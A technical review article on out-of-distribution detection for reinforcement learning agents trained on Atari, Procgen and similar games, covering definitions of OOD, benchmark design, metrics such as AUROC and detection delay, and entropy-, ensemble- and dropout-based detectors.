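# Out-of-distribution detection for deep reinforcement learning agents trained on video games

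## Why a game-playing agent needs to notice unfamiliar frames

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that are unlike the data a machine learning system was trained on. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, but the same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Video games are convenient for studying such agents because a game has a screen, a few buttons and a score, and researchers can alter the screen or the rules at will.

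In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, earning points for each brick broken. An agent that plays Breakout receives frames, outputs joystick actions, and tries to maximize its return, the total reward it collects in an episode. If Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) appears in the frames after training, the rules of the game stay the same and the agent still chooses an action at every step. But the ball is harder to pick out, so the agent will probably play worse as the noise grows. In *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that a reliable system should raise an alert when it meets unfamiliar observations that it is not equipped to handle. They designed a detector, MDX, to do this and tested it on Atari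 games and other tasks.

### How the agent learns to play

Reinforcement learning formally models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. In Breakout, it determines how the ball moves and what happens when it hits something. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next without the earlier history. During training, the agent usually maximizes a discounted return, in which a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1.

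A deep Q-network (DQN), which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2013, learns to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and plays as well as it can from then on. The network outputs one estimate per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest, apart from some random moves for exploration. After an action that earns reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, Q(s, a) should equal r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions. If breaking a brick earns 1 point, the best next value is 5 and γ is 0.99, the target is 5.95. If the network's estimate was 5.5, training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared gap. The agent learns from randomly sampled past moves, and an older copy of the network supplies the targets so that they do not shift with every update.

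Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, learns the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return to expect from the current state. After the agent has played for a while, training computes an advantage *A* for each move, which measures how much better the outcome was than the network's estimate. Moves with a positive advantage become more probable, and moves with a negative advantage become less probable. PPO limits each update because a large update on limited data can ruin a working policy. Let ρ be a move's new probability divided by its probability under the policy that gathered the data. The objective is the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, with ε often set to 0.2. At that setting, raising the probability of a good move by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further.

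Both methods usually receive several recent frames at once. A single Breakout frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the correct move could be left or right. Stacking the last four frames, the common choice on Atari, shows the motion and brings the input closer to a Markov state. It also affects detection, because a corrupted frame stays in the stack for four consecutive decisions, even after the screen has cleared. At the usual rate of about fifteen decisions a second, this lasts roughly a quarter of a second.

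Atari games, which run on an emulator, are the oldest of the usual testbeds. *Rainbow* (2017) combined several refinements of DQN in one agent and compared it with DQN and six other published baselines on 57 of these games. Each game starts in much the same way every time, so an agent can do well by learning a fairly narrow range of screens. Procgen, a set of sixteen games from OpenAI, removes that shortcut by generating levels from random seeds, and a researcher can train an agent on a few hundred levels and test it on others. In VizDoom, which is built on the first-person shooter Doom, the agent sees only part of a three-dimensional map, and turning around can fill the whole frame with something new.

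### Why the action looks the same on a frame the agent never met

The trained network maps pixels to a few numbers, none of which measures how familiar the frame is, and it has no option to reject every action. In a DQN, some action always has the highest value, whatever the input. In PPO, a final softmax turns raw scores into action probabilities that sum to 1.

An unfamiliar frame can also produce lopsided action probabilities. If a policy with four actions produces raw scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the first action a probability of 71%. An odd frame that doubles the scores raises that probability to 95%, even though nothing about the frame makes the action a better move. Many of these networks are stacks of linear layers with simple cut-offs between them, so the gaps between raw scores often grow as the input moves further from the training data in one direction. Pixels have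 a maximum brightness, which limits this growth. Some unfamiliar frames do produce nearly even probabilities, but this isn't guaranteed.

Classifiers can assign high confidence to anomalous inputs, a well-known effect to which *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) traces the early work on neural OOD detection. A policy has much the same form as a classifier. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the MDX work, treats the PPO policy as a softmax classifier whose classes are the actions. The analogy is imperfect because low confidence on a familiar photograph usually means that the classifier is having difficulty with it, while a Breakout agent may have low confidence on a familiar frame because the ball is at the top of the screen and the paddle's direction makes no difference.

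An agent's errors also compound in a way that a classifier's do not. Mittag and colleagues point out that the policy helps to generate its own future inputs, since every action changes the next state. A noisy frame may cause the agent to misplace the paddle, which may lead to a position that it rarely met in training, even after the noise has gone. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) describe the aim of detection as preventing silent failures, for example by handing control to a human supervisor before the damage is done.

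### What counts as out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) input has a fairly natural definition for an image classifier. If the network has learned to sort cats from dogs, a photograph of a lorry is OOD because it is outside the set of labels. Video games have no list of classes that a strange frame could fall outside, and several actions may be equally good on the same frame. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, complained that the field had no common understanding of what OOD means, and definitions have not converged since then.

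Sedlmeier and colleagues give the plainest definition of out-of-distribution data, as data that deviates substantially from the training data. They tested detection on a 12-by-4 grid with a wall down the middle. During training, the agent started in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half. At test time, the two halves swapped roles. The walls and the effects of the four moves stayed the same, but the agent was now in positions relative to its target that had not occurred in training. This definition suits a detector that examines one observation at a time. Its weak point is the word "substantially", because almost every frame of a rich game differs from all earlier frames in some pixel, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

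Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish sensory from semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly, such as dust on a camera lens, changes what the agent observes but not the dynamics of the environment. A semantic anomaly, such as altered gravity, changes the transition function. Their benchmark creates both with the same kind of noise. It adds the noise either to the agent's observation, after the environment has moved to its next state as usual, or to the state before the transition, which changes what happens next. They call the detection of either kind of anomaly generalized OOD detection.

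A single frame may not show whether an anomaly is sensory or semantic. For example, an extra brick in the middle of the Breakout screen looks the same in both cases until the ball reaches it. The anomaly is sensory if the brick was only added to the image and the ball passes through it, and semantic if the brick is solid and the ball bounces off.

Haider and colleagues would reserve the term OOD for semantic changes, which they define as severe perturbations of the decision process that effectively shift the transition function by changing the dynamics or introducing new concepts. In their view, sensor noise alone does not qualify, because it leaves the underlying process intact and because, they argue, classical noise detection methods already apply to most reinforcement learning set-ups. They also tie the definition to behaviour, so that a severe perturbation should hurt the policy's performance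 and trigger the detector, while a minor one should leave any policy's performance unaffected and a detector cannot be expected to flag it. In their tests, which used simulated control tasks with no game screens, the minor disturbances changed the reward by at most 1%.

Heavy static on the Breakout screen doesn't change the game's dynamics, so it fails the first half of this definition, but it meets the second half if it ruins the agent's play. Haider and colleagues concede that their two extreme cases may oversimplify. For an agent that plays from pixels, it seems hard to justify leaving out a disturbance that lowers its score, whatever we call it.

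In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) define a transition as OOD if its probability at deployment differs from the training distribution. They separate two causes. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state that it saw too rarely in training, or one whose outcome is highly random. In environment-based OOD execution, the transition function itself has changed. They argue that earlier approaches each catch only part of this, because methods that measure uncertainty about values miss perturbations, and methods that look for perturbed dynamics miss unfamiliar states.

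The formal definition goes further than the verbal one. Comparing the two transition functions directly would not flag highly random states, because the randomness was already present in training. Prashant and colleagues therefore compare the actual next state with the one expected from training, and count the transition as OOD if the probability of a mismatch exceeds a tolerance δ. Suppose a monster turns left or right at a junction with equal probability, as it did throughout training. The best single guess about its next position is wrong half the time, so any δ below 0.5 marks this familiar event as OOD. That may be right for a machine that should avoid unpredictable situations, but it is a poor fit for a game whose ordinary play depends on chance.

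The definitions give different answers even for simple changes to Breakout. The answers below are interpretations of how each definition applies to the screen and are not based on experiments.

| Change to Breakout | Unfamiliar observation? | Severe perturbation of the decision process? | Transition unlike training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy static over the screen | Yes | No, the dynamics are intact | Yes, if the screen counts as the state |
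| Ball at twice its highest speed in training | Not in one frame; visible in a stack | Yes | Yes |
| A pattern of bricks that the agent never reached in training | Yes | No | Yes, for lack of experience |
| Static too faint to affect play | Barely | No | Yes, on a strict reading |

A detector that does not flag the fast ball in a single frame is correct under the first definition but wrong under the other two. The choice of definition therefore also determines what input the detector needs. An unfamiliar picture can be detected from one observation, but detecting a change in the rules may also require the action and the next frame, which transition and sequence detectors use. For games, the evidence so far is mostly about unfamiliar pictures. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro changed the physics only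 in non-visual tasks and corrupted the observations in the visual ones.

### Detection, robustness and generalization

Detection means flagging an unfamiliar observation, while robustness means playing well despite it. An agent can have either one without the other. For example, a policy may play well through static that no detector flags, or a detector may work perfectly on a policy that fails at the slightest noise. Training on noisy frames is a common way to make an agent robust, and it also changes which frames count as unfamiliar, because that noise becomes part of the training data. Whether a detector should flag a frame that doesn't affect play depends on the detector's purpose. Haider and colleagues' rule for minor perturbations implies that it should not, but an operator who worries that a slightly dirty lens will get worse might reasonably want a warning.

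It makes sense to define the training distribution as the level generator with its settings, rather than the particular levels it produced, and to treat a new level from it as in-distribution. If the distribution included only the training levels, every new level would be OOD, because the agent has never seen its layout. An alarm on each new level would be a nuisance if the agent has learned the game in general. Procgen exists largely to measure this kind of generalization, the ability to play well on new material from the same source. The distinction between sensory and semantic anomalies does not settle whether a new level is OOD, because the screen works properly and the rules still hold.

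Defining every level from the training generator as in-distribution can also fail. An agent trained on very few levels may have memorized them and play badly on the next one from the same generator. An alarm would be useful there, even though the level is in-distribution by definition. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new level, and the problem may not be apparent from either its skill or the frame's appearance.

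## Building a fair test of detection

Researchers can make almost any detector look accurate by testing it on a drastic change to the screen or on the same change they used in training. To avoid this, they can decide before training a detector what counts as familiar, which shifts to test and how to measure success.

### Collecting familiar episodes

Definitions of OOD differ, so the test has to begin by stating what counts as familiar, including whether new levels from the training generator do. It should also state the settings of ordinary play, such as the difficulty and how often the agent moves at random. If only the altered episodes contain random moves, a detector may respond to those moves and appear to have found the alteration. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) had agents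 with discrete actions move at random 5% of the time in both clean and altered episodes.

The trained agent then plays clean episodes with its weights frozen, and each episode should serve one purpose. For every agent, Mittag and colleagues used 30 clean episodes to fit the detectors, 20 to measure how scores normally vary over an episode, 20 to set the alarm threshold and 20 for the final test. If the same episodes were used for fitting and testing, the false-alarm rate would probably look too low, because detectors tend to give lower scores to the data they were fitted on. Game data should also be split by episode rather than by frame. Neighbouring Breakout frames are almost identical, so a random split of frames would put near copies of the fitting data into the test.

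They also trained ten agents per environment and counted each agent, not each episode, as one observation in their significance tests. Twenty episodes from one agent all depend on that agent's behavior and the detector fitted to it, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work on another agent.

### Holding out whole kinds of shift

Suppose researchers give a Breakout agent a detection head, an extra output that estimates whether a frame is unfamiliar. They train the head on clean frames and frames with a grey rectangle, then test it on new frames with grey rectangles in new places, and it gets nearly all of them right. The head may have learned only that a straight grey edge means "unfamiliar". The test measures how well it recognizes grey rectangles, so the result gives no reason to expect an alarm when the picture is upside down or the ball moves at twice its usual speed.

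The remedy is to split the shifts as well as the episodes. Some shifts can be used for training and others for tuning settings such as the learning rate or the weight of the detection loss. The rest should be held out until the final test. Tuning shifts can't be reused as test shifts, because trying fifty settings and keeping the one that works best on a shift also fits the detector to that shift.

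The training and test sets should contain different kinds of shift, not just different strengths of the same kind. Doubling the strength of Gaussian noise does not make it a new kind of shift, and isolated white pixels are fairly similar to it. There is no agreed measure of how different two corruptions must be to count as separate kinds, so it seems sensible to report results for similar and dissimilar shifts separately.

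Mittag and colleagues warn that publishing a set of anomalies allows later detectors to overfit to it, and they recommend held-out families of anomalies as the best defence. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend evaluating agents on held-out variations of the training task. For a detector that learns from noisy patches, the held-out set could contain recoloured sprites, new mazes and altered physics.

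### Test shifts for games

Some of the shifts that researchers can apply to a game are easier to detect from a single frame than others. The last column of this table is an interpretation, not an experimental result.

| Kind of shift | Example | Visible in one frame? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Static over the Breakout screen | Yes |
| Flipped frame | Breakout upside down, with the bricks at the bottom | Yes |
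| Changed textures or sprites | Freeway with every car black | Yes |
| Unseen level | Ms. Pac-Man in a maze absent from training | Yes, but it may count as familiar |
| Changed physics | A slight drift on the ball in Breakout | Usually not; the motion shows it |
| Another game | Pong frames sent to a Breakout agent | Yes |

Adding static, flipping the image or using frames from another game takes only a few lines of code. Changing an Atari game itself is harder because the source code is not public. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) does it by overwriting values in the emulated console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, ten memory cells hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. The first release had 50 variations on 16 games, and the suite had grown to more than 224 variations on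 over 33 games by the time Blüml and colleagues wrote.

Delfosse and colleagues also measured how these changes affected PPO agents that had trained on the original games. Black cars reduced the average Freeway score from 31.4 to 24.6, and a different maze reduced the Ms. Pac-Man score from 2,312 to 456. In Lazy Enemy, a variation of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still after returning the ball. This change reduced the score from 16.0 to −12.6. Agents that trained on Lazy Enemy scored 18.1, so the new game was no harder to learn. The original agents had learned to rely on the opponent's position instead of the ball's.

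Such score drops help identify the shifts a detector most needs to catch, but they are easy to misread. In Kangaroo, PPO agents fell from 1,838 points to zero when the researchers removed the monkeys and falling coconuts. Agents trained without these dangers also scored zero. The original agents had been earning points by punching monkeys, so the drop reflects the loss of those points more than confusion over an unfamiliar screen.

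Delfosse and colleagues say that their gameplay changes, such as Lazy Enemy, involve no distribution shift in pixel values. That is roughly true of individual pixels, but their arrangement may still be unusual. The normal opponent follows the ball up and down, so a frame with the ball far above or below the opponent's paddle should be rare in training. A detector could in principle flag such a frame without information about motion. Blüml and colleagues made a subtler change, moving the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels, which people often fail to notice.

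Delfosse and colleagues suggest HackAtari as a test suite for novelty detection, though they used it to study misaligned behaviour. Their results show which changes hurt an agent's performance, but not whether a detector would flag them.

### Measuring detection

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of all familiar–unfamiliar pairs in which the unfamiliar example has the higher OOD score. Suppose three familiar frames score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar frames score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar frame at 0.3 scores higher than two of the familiar frames, and the other two unfamiliar frames score higher than all three. That puts 8 of the 9 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.89. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, and random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

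AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how rare unfamiliar frames are, but AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, does depend on rarity. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unfamiliar frames that the detector catches. A common way to compute AUPRC is to set the threshold at each unfamiliar frame's score in turn and average the resulting precisions. In the example, precision is 1 at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5, and 3/4 at 0.3, where the clean frame at 0.4 also triggers an alarm, so the average is 0.92. If every clean score occurred a hundred times, AUROC would still be 0.89, but the precision at 0.3 would fall to 3/103 and AUPRC to 0.68. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of unfamiliar frames in the test, so an AUPRC means little unless the researchers also report that share.

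To find the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, researchers usually lower the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar examples, then measure the share of clean examples it flags. Catching all three unfamiliar frames in the example requires a threshold of 0.3, which flags one clean frame in three. A detector with random scores would flag about 95% of clean frames. This measure is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator can't use it to set an alarm, because the threshold depends on scores for unfamiliar examples that nobody has in advance. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance in a game. At fifteen decisions a second, a rate of 5% means about 45 flagged frames per minute of ordinary play.

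Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of an anomaly to the first alarm, measured at the threshold the detector would use in operation. If no alarm sounds, evaluators usually record the number of steps from the start of the anomaly to the end of the episode. Leaving these episodes out would make a detector that misses the hard cases look better than it is. Delay should also be reported with the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags every frame has a delay of zero.

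### Whether common tests are too easy

In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (AAMAS 2022), Müller, Illium and colleagues argued that most existing work applied traditional anomaly detection to data that happened to come from an agent. One of their examples, whose description fits the early version of the detector by Zhang and colleagues, used Gaussian noise, small perturbations computed to mislead the network, and observations from another environment. Another study flipped the observations vertically. The methods ignored the order of the observations, and Müller and colleagues suspected that a pretrained vision model could catch many of these shifts because they look so different from the training data.

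They wanted subtler anomalies that belong to the environment and may develop over time, such as road workers who might occasionally appear in a driving task after training. They also objected that noise is easy to anticipate, so designers can often make the agent robust to it and may not need to detect it.

That position paper had no experiments, but OOD-RL-Bench later provided some evidence on how much the type of anomaly matters. Mittag and colleagues trained one deep Q-network to play LunarLander, a simulated control task in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent receives eight numbers, such as its position, speed and tilt, and no image. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes and tested them on nine anomalies, with 20 episodes for each. Every anomaly began a third of the way through an episode of up to 500 steps. For each anomaly, the table gives the highest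 AUROC any detector achieved and that detector's false-alarm rate when it catches 95% of anomalous steps.

| Anomaly | What changes | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random errors in every reading | 0.999 | 0% |
| Correlation break | Some readings swap places in time | 0.999 | 0% |
| Feature dropout | Readings randomly become zero | 0.998 | 0% |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | 0.997 | 1% |
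| Dynamics scaling | Each step changes the state by too much | 0.927 | 17% |
| Stuck actuator | The lander often repeats an earlier engine action | 0.919 | 51% |
| Gradual drift | Dynamics scaling that grows over 200 steps | 0.869 | 49% |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | 0.697 | 85% |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Dynamics scaling only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

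A test with only noise and dropout would have made the problem look solved. Late readings are much harder to detect because each one is an ordinary reading from a few steps earlier. The same would be true of a game whose screen lags behind the controls. Picking the best of eight detectors after seeing the results makes these figures optimistic, so the poor figures are especially informative. AUROC alone is also not enough, since the apparently good 0.919 for the stuck actuator comes with false alarms on half of the clean steps.

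The results support Müller and colleagues' main point, at least on this task, but noise tests are still useful because static can ruin a game agent's play. The difficulty of detection also depends on how strong the change is. In the same benchmark, one detector's AUROC on dynamics scaling rose from 0.61 to 0.93 as the severity rose from 0.1 to 0.8, so a researcher who chose the severity after seeing the scores could report almost any AUROC in that range.

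Mittag and colleagues guarded against this in their second study by measuring how much each anomaly altered the data and fixing five strengths before they ran any detector. They excluded 15 of 54 combinations of task and anomaly because they could not control the effect properly. Three of the four anomaly types in their main comparison were noise, dropout and a shift in the readings, all of which looked trivial in LunarLander. Even so, at the weakest strength the leading detector had an average AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM, Haider and colleagues' detector, which scores the error in its prediction of the next state. The gap shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02 at the upper strengths. Tests with weak corruption can therefore show differences between detectors that nearly disappear when the corruption is strong.

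The complaint about sequence is stronger for games, where altered physics may not be visible in any single frame. Later researchers partly addressed it by using noise that is correlated over time. The demand for anomalies that nobody could anticipate is harder to meet, because whoever writes a test has anticipated the anomalies in it. Holding out some kinds of shift is a reasonable compromise, because designers at least build the detector without them. Müller and colleagues themselves accept that complex anomalies are specific to one domain and make tests less general.

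The two benchmark studies also show how much delay depends on the threshold. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874, but took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data, which anomalous scores rarely exceeded. In the second study, the threshold was the 95th percentile of clean scores, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The tasks and anomalies also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement.

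### Scores that drift during an episode

A detector's scores can change over an episode even when nothing is wrong. In Breakout, the wall loses bricks as play goes on, so late frames may look less familiar than early ones. Suppose the scores rise steadily from 0.1 to 0.4 for this reason, and static that appears in the frames a third of the way through has no effect on them. Every score after the static starts is still higher than every score before it, so comparing the two parts of the episode would give an AUROC of 1 even though the detector has not responded to the static.

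Mittag and colleagues removed this confound with a matched-time comparison. For each altered episode, they ran a clean episode from the same random seed and compared the two episodes' scores at each step. In the Breakout example, the two scores would be equal at every step and the AUROC would be 0.5, which correctly shows that the detector has found nothing.

They also measured the size of the problem by labelling the later part of clean LunarLander episodes as anomalous. A detector whose scores don't drift during an episode should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these false labels. The detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge reached 0.812, and five others were between 0.64 and 0.68. Across the real anomalies, the ordinary comparison made the trajectory-divergence detector and PEDM look about equally good, with average AUROCs of 0.901 and 0.935. With matched times, the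 averages fell to 0.539 and 0.874.

Two episodes compared at the same time step can still be in different situations. If static makes a Breakout agent miss the ball, the two episodes soon have different bricks and ball positions, and a detector may respond to those differences. Mittag and colleagues avoided this for noise, dropout and three other anomalies by altering recordings of finished episodes, so the agent never acted on the altered readings. They applied the stuck actuator and the changes in dynamics during live play, so the detector's input included the consequences. For a corrupted game screen, running both versions would be useful, since the recorded one isolates the effect of the corrupted picture and the live one includes the agent's mistakes. A live test also needs a rule for episodes that end early, because an agent that loses its last life at step 200 has no step 300 to compare.

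### A control that removed an expected advantage

In the second study, Mittag and colleagues tested a detector called ACTI, which compares how well two networks predict each transition. One network predicts the next state from the current state and action. The other predicts the current state from the next state and the same action. Some ordinary transitions are hard to predict, so a detector that used only the forward network might flag them as anomalies. The researchers hoped that comparing the two networks would cancel out this shared difficulty and leave a clearer sign of an anomaly.

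They compared ACTI with 14 other detectors on five control tasks and on Breakout in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari-style games with a 10-by-10 grid. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, while PEDM had 0.917. On Breakout, ACTI scored 0.909 and PEDM 0.805. The Breakout test is the closest either study comes to a video game, although the detectors received 128 numbers from a fixed random projection of the last four frames rather than the frames themselves.

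As a further control, the researchers tested a forward-only version of ACTI with the same network design, calibration and smoothing. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The forward-only version also had a slightly higher AUPRC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, so the researchers recommended it over their original design. Without this control, the ranking would have looked like support for the backward model.

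Most of the measured improvement came from simpler parts. At the middle strength, averaging the score over 20 steps instead of one raised AUROC by 0.040 but added about four steps of delay. Comparing each score with the normal value for that point in the episode added 0.009. Giving the networks the agent's action added 0.010 across all strengths, although the estimated gain had been 0.09 in a pilot with one agent and no matched-time comparison.

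The same kind of control would be useful for an agent trained on corrupted frames. The comparison agent should have the same network and amount of training, but without the corrupted frames. If the first agent's detection head raises alarms from an average over 20 frames, the comparison agent's scores need the same averaging. Otherwise, an improvement from averaging could look like an effect of training on corrupted frames.

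## Detecting unfamiliar frames with an agent trained only to play

An agent trained only on clean frames can still provide an OOD score. Its network turns each frame into internal features and then into action probabilities or value estimates, and researchers have built detectors from each of these. Training on synthetic corruption takes extra work and may lower the agent's game score, so it is worth doing only if the resulting detector outperforms these simpler ones on held-out shifts.

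None of the detectors needs an example of an unfamiliar frame. Some work on any trained agent, while others need dropout in the network from the start of training, several copies of the agent, or an extra network that learns from the same frames.

### Action probabilities and entropy

The simplest score is 1 − max π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action *a* on frame *s* and the maximum is over all actions. With four actions, the score is 0 if the policy puts all its probability on one action and 0.75 if it gives each action the same probability. PPO already computes these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation. It comes from image classification, where researchers use the highest class probability as a baseline for OOD detection.

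Sedlmeier and colleagues point out that scores designed for classifiers don't apply directly to a DQN, which outputs action values instead of probabilities. A softmax would turn the values into probabilities, but doubling every reward in the game would double the values and make the probabilities more lopsided, even though the frames and the best moves stayed the same.

Policy entropy takes all the action probabilities into account. Its formula is H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions. With natural logarithms and four actions, it ranges from 0 when one action has all the probability to 1.39 when all four are equally likely. Suppose one policy gives 50% to each of two actions, and another gives 50% to one action and splits the rest evenly among the other three. The highest probability is the same in both, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.24 for the second.

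Both scores measure how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions, which is a poor indicator of whether a frame is familiar. In Breakout, the fire button launches the ball but has no effect while the ball is in play. A good policy that needs to hold the paddle still may therefore split its probability evenly between firing and doing nothing, which gives an entropy of 0.69 on a familiar frame. PPO training often includes a bonus for high entropy, which encourages exploration and makes such ties more likely to persist.

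An unfamiliar frame can cause the opposite error. If it doubles raw scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the policy favors the first action more strongly and its entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.26. A detector using either score would rate the unfamiliar frame as more familiar than the ordinary one.

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues tested the entropy score, which they called PEOC, in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020). They reasoned that good play is mostly non-random, so training should lower the entropy on frames the agent has seen and leave it higher on others. They used CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right of the level. They trained 40 PPO agents, each on its own set of four levels, and kept the eight whose return reached the maximum of 10. The familiar frames came from further play on each agent's four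 training levels, and the unfamiliar ones came from new levels made by the same generator.

The entropy of the fully trained policy had a median AUROC of 0.63 across the eight agents (range 0.52 to 0.76). The entropy of a snapshot of each policy, saved after its first training update, did better, with a median of 0.74 (range 0.71 to 0.78). For comparison, the researchers fitted three detectors that do not use the policy. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild familiar frames and gives a high score to frames it rebuilds badly, had a median of 0.65. Two detectors based on generative adversarial networks had medians of 0.65 and 0.69.

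The success of the early snapshot is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind PEOC, because after one update an agent can barely play and training has had little chance to lower its entropy on familiar frames. Sedlmeier and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the network's early layers at first respond to general visual features, and that further training keeps the features that matter for play at the expense of those that help detection. If they are right, learning the game discards some of the information needed for detection, which puts every detector that uses a fully trained agent at a disadvantage.

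Using the early snapshot also means running a second network beside the agent, which roughly doubles the computation for each decision. The test counts new levels from the training generator as OOD, which is reasonable for agents that have probably memorized their four training levels. But an agent that had learned to play CoinRun in general should be decisive on new levels too, and this generalization would make its entropy score do worse on the test.

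### Disagreement between value estimates

A value estimate can be uncertain because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the agent has seen too few examples (epistemic uncertainty). More training will not help the agent predict which way a monster goes if it turns left or right at random, but it would improve the estimate for a pattern of bricks the agent has rarely seen. Epistemic uncertainty tends to be higher where training data are sparse, so it is a natural candidate for an OOD score.

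To detect unfamiliar frames, researchers obtain several estimates of the same action's value and compute how much they vary. For estimates y₁ to y_T, the variance is (1/T) Σ y_t² − ((1/T) Σ y_t)². On a familiar frame, five estimates for moving the paddle left might be 5.4, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 and 5.6, with a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 0.004. On an unfamiliar frame, they might be 2, 4, 5.5, 7 and 9. The mean is still 5.5, so the agent's value estimate looks normal, but the variance is 5.8.

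Monte Carlo dropout gets its estimates by running one network several times, switching off random units each time. DropConnect switches off random weights instead. Both methods require the network to learn the game with this switching in place, so neither suits an agent already trained without it. An ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights. The bootstrap network, a version that needs less computation, gives a single network several output heads and trains each on a random part of the data. Another variant adds the output of a fixed random network to the heads, which helps their estimates stay different where no data have made them agree.

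Ten dropout passes take about ten times as much computation as one ordinary decision. An ensemble of ten separate networks takes ten times as much computation both to run and to train, while ten heads on shared layers need little more than one.

#### Tests on control tasks

In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues compared dropout with ten passes and bootstrapping with ten heads on the small grid whose two halves swap roles at test time. The heads disagreed less on the familiar layout as training went on, and they disagreed more on the mirrored layout than on the familiar one throughout. Dropout did not separate the two layouts this way. Its uncertainty on the familiar layout sometimes rose with training, and at some points it was lower on the mirrored layout.

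One explanation is that ordinary dropout switches off units at the same rate however much data the network has seen, so its estimates need not converge. The researchers therefore also tried concrete dropout, which learns its dropout rates. They expected it to do better, but it had the same problem.

The group's next study, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), turned this idea into a complete detector called UBOOD. It flags a state if the variance for the chosen action is more than one standard deviation above the average on the training data. The group tested it on two tasks that don't use game images: grid layouts that differed more and more from the training layout, and LunarLander with the landing pad in new places.

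The measure of success was the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). With bootstrap heads, F1 on the grid ranged from 0.674 for the mildest change to 0.958, and on LunarLander it reached 0.903. With concrete dropout, it ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 on the grid and from 0.280 to 0.484 on LunarLander. The heads' disagreement also rose as the agent's return fell, giving some indication of how badly the agent was doing. Dropout's uncertainty, however, dropped sharply between two grid layouts even though the return also fell.

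The F1 of 0.674 may reflect hardly any detection, because a detector that flags every step scores 0.667 if familiar and unfamiliar steps are equally common. The threshold is also loose, since about 16% of the variances on familiar data would exceed it if they followed a bell curve. Dropout still did far worse than the heads under the same rule.

#### Corrupted frames in Pong

In their 2021 benchmark, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro extended the comparison to game images. They trained DQN agents on clean Pong, then corrupted the frames with Gaussian noise, impulse noise (random black and white pixels), motion blur or pixelation. They scored the detectors on corruptions that made the agent fail. The benchmark has no ordinary dropout result for Pong, so the table compares DropConnect with an ensemble. It gives the average AUROC over five trials, from the mildest corruption scored to the strongest.

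| Corruption of Pong frames | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.681, 0.744, 0.815 | 0.635, 0.731, 0.825 |
| Impulse noise | 0.691, 0.756, 0.814 | 0.652, 0.759, 0.830 |
| Motion blur | 0.695, 0.668, 0.665 | 0.897, 0.859, 0.834 |
| Pixelation | 0.589, 0.558 | 0.823, 0.634 |

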